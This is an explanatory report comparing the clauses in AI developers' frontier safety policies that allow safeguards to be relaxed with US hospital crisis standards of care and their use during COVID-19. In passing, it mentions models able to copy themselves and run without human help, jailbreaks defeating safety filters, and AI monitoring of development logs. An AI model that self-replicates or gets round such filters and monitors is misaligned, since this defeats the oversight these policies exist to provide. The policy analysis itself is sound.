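# Writing AI safety commitments that specify when and how they may be relaxed

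## AI safety policies and hospital crisis standards explained

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises to add protections as their models become more dangerous. Those promises can become hard to keep if an unforeseen emergency arises, or if a rival that has made no similar promise pulls ahead. A company can specify in advance when it may lower a protection and who may make that decision. Hospitals in the United States have planned this way for well over a decade, for disasters that leave them short of beds, staff or ventilators, and their plans offer a detailed precedent for people drafting AI policies.

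### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities require which safeguards, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. "Frontier" means the most capable current models. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy), monitoring, or a delay. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

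OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows how the parts work together. The research group METR, which proposed such policies in 2023, quotes the policy's second version in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against what novices could do with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, another company's release of an equally dangerous model does not move the threshold.

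Once a model crosses this threshold, OpenAI commits to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and to suitable security controls during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole process of making a known one without a human. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

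As of December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published AI safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve policies describe deployment safeguards, but only nine name conditions for halting deployment and eight name conditions for halting development. A few of the policies therefore contain little that a developer could be forced to relax in an emergency.

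Most of the policies began as voluntary promises. Several companies started publishing them in September 2023. Sixteen then agreed to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, though each developer still sets its own thresholds.

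A developer can also rewrite its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. A rewrite replaces the old promise, whereas a relaxation clause keeps the promise and specifies when, how and by whose decision the developer may lower a safeguard. Hospital planners have spent years working on rules of this kind.

### Crisis standards of care

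Crisis standards of care are planned rules for medical care when shortages make normal care impossible and some patients will be worse off. The standard definition comes from the Institute of Medicine (2009), an advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. The US health department had asked for guidance during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and a committee produced it hastily, around a single four-day meeting. The committee defined crisis standards as "a substantial change in usual healthcare operations and the level of care" that hospitals can deliver, made necessary by a pervasive disaster such as a pandemic or a catastrophic one such as an earthquake.

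The definition also required that specific circumstances justify the change and that a state government formally declare it, recognising that crisis operations will last for a sustained period. The declaration activates legal powers and protections for the doctors and nurses who must ration treatment.

Under crisis standards, a doctor may withhold a scarce treatment from one patient because another would benefit more, which would be unacceptable on an ordinary day. But the Institute of Medicine insisted that "it is the situation that changes during disasters" and that ethical standards stay the same. Clinicians still owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give, and they are still accountable for what they do. Its committee asked every state to build its plan from five elements: an ethical grounding, engagement with the public and health workers, legal authority, clear triggers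 and lines of responsibility, and evidence-based clinical methods.

Two longer reports followed. *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hick and Hanfling, 2020) describes the 2012 report as a framework for the whole system, with steps for hospitals, ambulance services, public health agencies and outpatient clinics. The 2013 report was a toolkit for choosing the signals that should prompt a hospital to move from one level of care to the next.

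The formal declaration is the part of the 2009 definition that has aged worst. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a later National Academy of Medicine paper by a group of planners, says a crisis exists when a shortage forces decisions that put a patient or a health worker at risk of a poor outcome, whether or not anyone has declared it. The Minnesota Department of Health takes the same view in its guidance. The 2009 wording combined the fact of an emergency with an official's announcement of one. Because either can occur without the other, anyone who writes a relaxation clause has to decide which of the two it depends on.

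### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

Planners sort the strain on a hospital into three levels. In conventional care, the hospital uses its usual intensive care unit and staff, and every patient gets normal treatment.

In contingency care, the intensive care unit is full, so the hospital treats critically ill patients in the rooms where people normally wake up after surgery. Their care should still be "functionally equivalent" to usual care. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Framework for Contingency Conditions and Crisis Standards of Care* (2026) sets two conditions for this. Staff must expect outcomes substantially similar to the usual ones, with no deaths or serious harm resulting from the altered care, and the care must still centre on the individual patient.

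In crisis care the recovery rooms are full as well. The hospital may treat people in classrooms and other places not meant for patients, or it may have no suitable space left at all. Somebody then has to decide who gets the next proper bed, and the person who does not get it may die as a result. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee that oversaw Hick and Hanfling's document, explained in its covering letter why this level differs in kind. While supplies last, doing the best for each patient is also best for the group, because the group's outcome is just the sum of the individual ones. In a crisis, doing the best for one patient can use resources that would have done more good for others, making the group's outcome worse.

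Hospitals are supposed to resist lowering their standard of care during a shortage. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Patient Care Strategies for Scarce Resource Situations* (2019) ranks responses to a shortage roughly in order of preference. Hospitals should first stockpile supplies before a shortage begins. After that, they should substitute an equivalent drug or device, adapt one that is not equivalent but is good enough (such as an anaesthesia machine in place of a ventilator), use less, and clean and reuse single-use items. The last resort is to take a resource from one patient and give it to another who has a better prognosis or greater need.

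The boundary between contingency and crisis is less clear in practice than in theory. Running out of ventilators is plainly a crisis. Giving each nurse one more patient or slightly shortening each dialysis session adds risk gradually, and *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* calls this a grey area.

### How a plan works, step by step

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) is one of the more detailed plans. It covers intensive care beds, ventilators and similar resources.

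When a hospital faces a shortage, it must first stretch what it has by postponing non-urgent care and preparing extra space and staff for critical care. Meanwhile, managers watch for indicators, which are measurements or forecasts that warn of trouble ahead. A trigger is an observable condition that allows or requires a decision on whether to relax the rules. In the Minnesota Department of Health's scheme, some triggers are automatic, with an action scripted beforehand, while others require managers to analyze the situation.

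A hospital that can no longer provide the usual standard of care, or expects to lose that ability, must then make a request by calling a state duty officer, who is available day and night. State officials first try to solve the problem by sending patients to another hospital or moving supplies and staff to the one in difficulty. Activation, the formal decision that the exceptional rules now apply, follows only if these efforts fail, and the hospital makes that decision in coordination with the state.

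From that point a triage team, rather than the treating doctors, decides which patients get intensive care. Triage means sorting patients by their condition and likely outcome. The team consists of several senior physicians with experience in critical care, at least one supervising nurse and an administrator who keeps the records. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health says this separation makes decisions more objective, avoids conflicts of commitment and spares doctors some moral distress. Hick and Hanfling add that it lets the bedside doctor keep serving the individual patient while someone else looks after the group.

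The team gives each adult a priority score from 1 to 8, where a lower score means higher priority. One to four points come from SOFA, a measure of how badly six organ systems are failing, whose accuracy is disputed. The team adds another four points if two doctors are both highly confident that some other condition will probably kill the patient within a year. For example, a SOFA result of 11 is worth three points, which puts a patient in the middle priority group (scores of 3 to 5). If that patient also has an advanced cancer that will probably be fatal within the year, the score rises to seven, which is in the lowest priority group (6 to 8). At least twice a day, hospital leaders and the triage team work out how many of the groups the hospital can currently treat. If patients are still tied after a closer look at their prospects, children go ahead of adults, and after that the team may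 draw lots.

Patients receive intensive care beds on a trial basis. The team reassesses everyone in intensive care at regular intervals, including patients admitted before the crisis standards were activated. If high-priority patients are waiting, a patient whose chances have become very poor loses the bed.

Patients, families and clinicians can appeal an initial decision only on the grounds that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker. Appeals of a decision to withdraw treatment get a fuller hearing before a separate oversight committee, which needs three members for a quorum and decides by simple majority. No one can appeal the scoring system itself, and the committee must work quickly enough to avoid harming patients waiting for care.

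The crisis rules lapse when every affected hospital can meet demand at the contingency level, or when moving patients elsewhere becomes workable. Afterwards, the state reviews the triage data, and each health system writes a formal report on its patients' outcomes.

The plan's floor consists of protections that no emergency permits anyone to relax. For example, the triage team may never count race, disability, ability to pay or perceived social worth against a patient. No hospital may take a ventilator that a patient brought from home. People who are refused intensive care still receive treatment for their symptoms.

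*Crisis Standards of Care Implementation at the State Level* (Margus, Sarin and colleagues, 2020) found that when COVID-19 arrived, in March 2020, 19 states had finished crisis standards and 17 were still developing them. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) also included plans for pandemic influenza, and checked 31 state documents against the elements from 2009. Twenty-two dealt with legal authority. Only 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility, which is a poor result because people need these to know when the exception starts and who starts it.

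### The problem the two have in common

Keeping a rule written in calm conditions may do more harm than breaking it once conditions change. Hospitals' ordinary rule is to keep a patient on a ventilator for as long as it might help. In a bad enough shortage, other patients who would have recovered on the same machine can die because of that rule.

Suppose an AI developer has promised to hold back a model until it has safeguards against the model's use in hacking. A wave of cyberattacks then begins, and the model could help defenders find and repair the flaws that the attackers are exploiting. Keeping the promise may leave the defenders worse off, but releasing the model early may also help the attackers.

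A hospital does not create its own shortage and has little to gain from one, whereas a developer that lowers a safeguard will often release a product sooner. Triage also distributes risk among patients who all need the same resource, while a dangerous model can hurt people with no connection to it.

If a policy leaves out the exception, someone will still make the hard choice, but under pressure and with no agreed procedure. The Minnesota Department of Health warns that impromptu decisions of this kind put basic ethical commitments at risk. Yet written exceptions have critics even in medicine, where Margus and colleagues report substantial concern among health workers that the very idea of crisis standards implies an aim to lower standards.

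The drafter of a frontier safety policy has to decide whether the promise is safer with or without a relaxation clause. If the policy includes one, the drafter also has to settle who decides that an emergency has arrived and how to word the clause so that a competitor's progress doesn't count as an emergency. Hospital plans help least with competition, because they start from a shortage of beds or staff and don't need to account for what rival hospitals are doing.

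## What AI developers' policies already say about relaxing them

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its rules for lowering safeguards since 2023. Its first policy had an exception for a global emergency, and a later one had an exception that applied if competitors acted recklessly. The current policy makes fewer firm promises, so it needs fewer exceptions. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also take other developers' behaviour into account. Most of these clauses are only a few sentences long, and small differences in wording determine how much they allow a company to do.

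### The emergency clause of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. A model reaches ASL-3, for example, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

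The exception appears in the instructions for updating the policy. Anthropic wrote that in a "situation of extreme emergency" it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as it could.

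No ordinary competitor fits that description. But the rogue state is only an example, and Anthropic did not define the emergency any further or say who could declare one. Because the clause is part of the update procedure, the board of directors would presumably have to approve the loosening after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's risk findings. Anthropic set no minimum level of protection, no expiry date and no procedure for restoring the old rules.

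In version 1.0, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline of what people could do without advanced AI, and accepted that this baseline could move. If defences against biological attack improved, or dangerous information became easier to find, a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 and need fewer safeguards. A separate footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could therefore take into account a pathogen recipe published in a textbook, but not the same recipe given out by a rival's chatbot.

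### The competitor footnote

By May 2025 Anthropic had reversed its position on rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a competitor clause, meaning one that allows relaxation depending on what other developers do. This clause is also a footnote. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world.

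Anthropic's justification was that it would add little to the risk other developers' systems already pose, which is an argument from marginal risk. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

The 2023 clause allowed a loosening only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. The 2025 footnote drops this condition and requires only that the loosening add little harm. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would also have consulted governments about the decision, whereas the footnote only has the company lobby them for regulation.

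The condition is also easier to meet. Anthropic set no standard of proof for deciding that a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold, which requires a forecast about an unreleased model inside another company. It also set no limit on how far the safeguards could be lowered. The footnote is attached to the rule on policy changes, so the usual procedure should apply. Under that procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

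Anthropic's changelog never mentions the footnote with the competitor clause. The only change it lists for version 2.2 concerns theft by insiders, so the clause must already have been in version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. A reader who relied on the changelog would not have learned that Anthropic had given up its 2023 position on competitors.

Anthropic did keep part of that position. In version 2.2, the threshold for chemical and biological weapons still compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A rival's release could therefore reduce the safeguards Anthropic required of itself after a model crossed the threshold, but it could not stop the model from crossing it.

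For ordinary delays, version 2.2 has a much stricter procedure, unchanged from version 2.1. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve an interim measure only if it gives "the same level of assurance". They might, for instance, block certain responses or switch users to a weaker model in the dangerous subject area. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem is security. It must also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security is in place.

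An interim measure is like contingency care in a hospital, where the method changes but the result should be nearly the same. The competitor footnote is closer to crisis care, because protection falls. Anthropic wrote a detailed procedure for interim measures but only three sentences for the competitor case, which is more serious.

### What changed in version 3

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, because of a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to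 prepare for.

Anthropic described its previous policy as a promise to make its own models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. That is not quite accurate, because the competitor footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond to a reckless rival. The rewrite went further by removing the unilateral promise to pause, and people disagree about whether this betrayed the trust of those who had relied on that promise.

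The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure. A table shows the company's plans and its industry-wide recommendations side by side for four capability thresholds. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations.

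The effect is clearest for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 required a model that could dramatically accelerate progress to be protected by at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop even states from stealing the weights. Version 3.4 includes comparable security in its recommendations to the industry, roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to check the logs, assess its models' alignment, improve its internal testing of safeguards, and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

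Anthropic's promises on weapons are firmer. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include filters that are hard to bypass, controls on who may be exempt from them, and security measures. Anthropic may change the details only if the new measures are at least as robust. This commitment is the closest the policy comes to a minimum standard, and it does not depend on what competitors do.

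### When version 3.4 still requires a delay

Some duties to delay remain in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios involving competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

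If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic must reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it has.

The remaining scenario applies however capable the models are. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

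Under version 2.2, Anthropic was bound to pause unless it found that a rival was behaving dangerously. Under version 3.4, it is bound to delay only if it finds that it is well ahead or that all its close competitors are careful. When Anthropic lacks the information to make these findings, it is therefore no longer bound to hold back. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

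Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic knows that one rival has excellent safeguards but knows almost nothing about the other's. It is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so neither duty to delay applies, even if the second rival is in fact very cautious.

Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic can choose to be more careful than the appendix requires. Version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause but does not require one outside the scenarios in Appendix A.

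### Extra disclosures and temporary deviations

Version 3.4 also has rules for a decision to go ahead despite high risk. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify them. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and still defend going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. In that case the report must also cover four subjects:

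- how the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what good, if any, would come from keeping its existing models available or building stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve it as well. The four disclosures have a lower threshold and apply whenever the justification rests even "partly" on marginal risk. The policy gives no test for when a partial reason becomes a major one, so someone at Anthropic has to judge.

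Another passage in Anthropic's policy gets less attention but may matter more from day to day. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk. The policy explicitly exempts temporary changes from that last requirement but does not define "temporary".

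This amounts to a general relaxation clause. Anthropic could weaken a monitoring system for a month without declaring an emergency or pointing to a competitor, and the public might not learn of it for up to six months. The rule has a practical purpose, because safeguards sometimes break or need replacing, but it sets no limit on the added risk and no deadline for restoring the safeguard.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

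OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on four conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
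- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- it shares information to support that claim.

This is the most carefully limited of the competitor clauses. OpenAI must confirm something that has already happened, whereas Anthropic's 2025 footnote allowed it to act on a forecast. The clause also affects only OpenAI's safeguards, not its thresholds, which have a fixed 2021 baseline.

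OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards, though. If the other company has released a model with no safeguards, almost any filter would be more protective. The condition on overall risk would then be the only real limit, and OpenAI judges whether that condition is met. The clause does not specify who decides, but under the framework's general procedure, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them.

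Google DeepMind took a broader approach in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This makes much of the policy conditional, and the condition for relaxing it is easy to meet, because rivals only have to decline to adopt comparable rules, even if they do nothing dangerous. Anthropic used similar reasoning a year later when it separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations.

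Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, takes competitors' models into account in its thresholds. Its most serious category covers models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique, which is the kind of argument Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out. On that reading, Meta's model would never have crossed the threshold, so Meta would not need a relaxation clause.

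### The clauses compared

The table covers the provisions that let a developer lower its safeguards or go ahead despite high risk. It omits Meta because Meta's policy allows this through its definition of a threshold rather than through a separate provision.

| Policy | Condition | Who decides | Floor | Time limit | Disclosure | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Not named; the board approves policy updates | None | None | Public explanation as far as possible | None |
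| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The board, if the decision counts as a policy change | None | None | Acknowledges the overall risk from AI | None |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Industry-wide risk is high, and the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons | None, but a new Risk Report every three to six months | Four extra subjects in the Risk Report | Duties to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close competitors are careful |
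| OpenAI (April 2025) | Confirmed: a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Not named in the clause; normally the leadership | More protective than the rival | None | Public acknowledgement, with supporting information | None |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Not named | None | None | None | None |

The clauses are weakest in the time limit column. None has an equivalent to the Massachusetts hospital plan's rule that the plan lapses once every affected hospital can cope at the contingency level. If a reckless competitor improved its safeguards or went out of business, neither Anthropic's 2025 footnote nor OpenAI's clause would require the company to restore its own safeguards. Version 3.4 does better, because Anthropic has to justify its position again in each new Risk Report and Appendix A can bring back a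 duty to delay.

### Using a clause, rewriting the policy or reinterpreting a term

Anthropic's documents, including its changelog, show no sign that it ever used its competitor footnote. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both state that the situation Anthropic feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report discusses both absolute and marginal risk. That alone does not mean the company relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead, since the special rules apply only if the absolute risk across the industry is high. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI uses the clause, because the company has to acknowledge it publicly.

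A company can also relax a commitment by rewriting its policy. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 security to protect model weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

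Anthropic argued that the old requirement did not fit the threat. It said the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that defeated the filters was more likely to lead to such use than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument may well be right. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement days before it first had to meet it, when it faced no emergency or reckless competitor, and called the change "a minor revision".

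Some rewrites loosen a rule in one respect and tighten it in another. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could significantly help expert teams create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is harder. But the weapon's consequences now only have to be comparable to those of COVID-19, so the threshold covers more weapons.

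Anthropic's rules for changing its policy have also loosened slightly. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new policy before any change took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day the change takes effect. Anthropic still provides a changelog and, for most versions, a marked-up copy, so outsiders can compare the wording.

Reinterpretation is harder to see. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the company will follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. So the people who have to meet an ambiguous requirement can also decide what it means, at least until that update.

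In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small departures from it. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests. Each change is defensible, but Anthropic made both after it had already departed from the rule in question.

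The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means double the normal rate, which is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

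Version 3.4 also clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without those tools, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that progress might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. The clarification fits that purpose, but it also means that fewer situations count as crossing the threshold.

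This wording took effect on 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had a week later, on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its assessment in November. In an amendment to its share prospectus dated 10 November, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety assessment covers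 a single model and the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

A comparable finding under version 2.2 would have required security strong enough to keep states from stealing the model's weights. Under version 3.4, the finding calls for Anthropic's own research projects, monitoring and reports. Appendix A may also apply, because its first scenario covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Whether Anthropic then has to delay depends on how close it believes its competitors are.

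The text may soon change again. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate framework on the speed of AI development. In its October roadmap, Anthropic suggests that rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without rules on the pace of research.

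## How hospital crisis standards were used in COVID-19

AI developers have left almost no public record of using their relaxation clauses, so drafters have to look elsewhere for experience, and hospitals have plenty of it. Most US states had a crisis plan of some kind when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, and over the next two years hospitals in almost every state reached crisis conditions. Few states formally activated their plans, and the triage teams at the centre of those plans rarely decided a real case. Doctors rationed care anyway, usually on their own judgement and often without calling it rationing.

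### The national count

The widest survey comes from the US health department's information service on disaster preparedness. For ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), staff looked for official declarations and news reports of crisis conditions in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They then asked federal field staff and state preparedness officials to add to the results and check them, and representatives of 80% of the states confirmed them. ASPR TRACIE published the review in March 2022 and looked it over again in March 2026. These are its main counts:

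| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| The state government declared crisis standards | 9 |
| Hospitals or a hospital association declared without the state | 11 |
| The state issued executive orders supporting crisis measures, such as looser licensing rules | 12 |
| The state announced that crisis standards were in effect but gave no further support | 3 |
| Crisis care apparently took place, with no declaration and no specific action | 15 |

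One county in Texas also declared crisis standards. At least 39 of the 42 jurisdictions without a state declaration had crisis conditions at some point. Some states that never made a declaration ran emergency hospitals outside the normal system, which ASPR TRACIE considers a clear sign that hospitals were overwhelmed.

Many of the states that declared a crisis did so at the very start of the pandemic, and granted broad legal protections that conditions at the time may not have justified. Some officials declared a crisis too early, but failing to declare a real one was far more common.

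Many state plans allowed hospitals to declare crisis standards themselves, but did not link these declarations to state help with supplies or with moving patients. Hospitals that declared on their own took on legal risk, and ASPR TRACIE could not see what they gained apart from public attention.

Many of the plans concentrated on formal triage of intensive care, which ASPR TRACIE concluded "was never systematically required". Some hospitals used it, as the Alaskan case below shows, but no state needed it across its whole hospital system.

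These counts are approximate. Some of the information may not have come from the body with the authority to declare, and a hospital that told reporters it was "operating in crisis conditions" may be counted as having declared crisis standards. ASPR TRACIE also gives no measurable test for crisis conditions, so the figure of 39 rests on judgement. Hick, Hanfling and Wynia (2022) write in *Hospital Planning for Contingency and Crisis Conditions* that all hospitals faced crisis conditions. The main finding still holds, because undeclared crises would outnumber declarations by more than two to one even if ASPR TRACIE had misjudged a third of the 39.

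Other sources give different totals. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* lists only Arizona and New Mexico. It was written in August 2021, before several states declared crisis standards during the Delta wave that autumn, and it counts only formal declarations that let hospitals triage ventilators and other intensive care resources under a state plan. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022) lists 13 states and the District of Columbia because it includes any order that made crisis standards easier to use, as well as decisions by hospitals. Delaware is on the list because several of its hospital systems acted on their own, and New York because it postponed non-urgent surgery in late 2021.

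The two sources disagree even about 2020, because the Network for Public Health Law adds New Hampshire, where an emergency order of 17 April required the health commissioner to adopt and activate the state's plan. An AI developer could cause the same confusion by publishing a relaxation clause without defining what counts as using it.

### New York City, spring 2020

New York had prepared for longer than most states. A state task force began work on rationing ventilators in 2007 and issued its final guidelines in 2015. Under the guidelines, hospitals would rank patients by SOFA, the organ failure score that Massachusetts also adopted, once the governor declared an emergency and invoked crisis standards. The governor never invoked the standards. *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics* (Fins, 2023) describes what followed. Fins sat on the task force and ran the ethics service at Weill Cornell, a large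 Manhattan hospital.

On 25 March a physicians' association, NYACP (2020), wrote to the governor to ask for a declaration of crisis standards and immunity for doctors who followed the state's guidelines. About a week later the president of the state medical society urged hospitals to use the 2015 guidelines even without an order. According to MPR News' *Ventilator shortages loom as states ponder rules for rationing* (2020), he said some emergency physicians were hearing the equivalent of "Use your best judgement. You're on your own."

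The state concentrated on finding more beds. Gotham Gazette reported that the governor had given this job, along with any decisions about allocating ventilators, to a council led by the heads of a hospital association and a large hospital group. The effort greatly increased capacity. Between mid-March and mid-May, Weill Cornell went from 100 intensive care beds to 230, and its sister hospital at Columbia went from 117 to 300. Staff turned operating theatres into intensive care units and adapted some ventilators to serve two patients at once.

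At the peak, on 3 April 2020, New York City's hospitals were admitting 1,650 new patients a day. Speakers from two of them, Montefiore and Bellevue, later said at a workshop that they had never had to choose who would get a ventilator (National Academies, *Crisis Standards of Care*, 2022).

Other things ran short instead, including dialysis fluid. COVID-19 damaged many patients' kidneys, which few people had expected of a respiratory disease, and at one point Weill Cornell had only enough fluid for three days. The kidney specialists asked the ethics service what to do. They could give full dialysis to the patients most likely to survive, or give everyone less than they needed and hope that more fluid arrived. Fins and his colleagues recommended the second option. Vikramjit Mukherjee, who directed intensive care at Bellevue, likewise said at the workshop that half-dialysis for 100 patients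 was better than full dialysis for 50.

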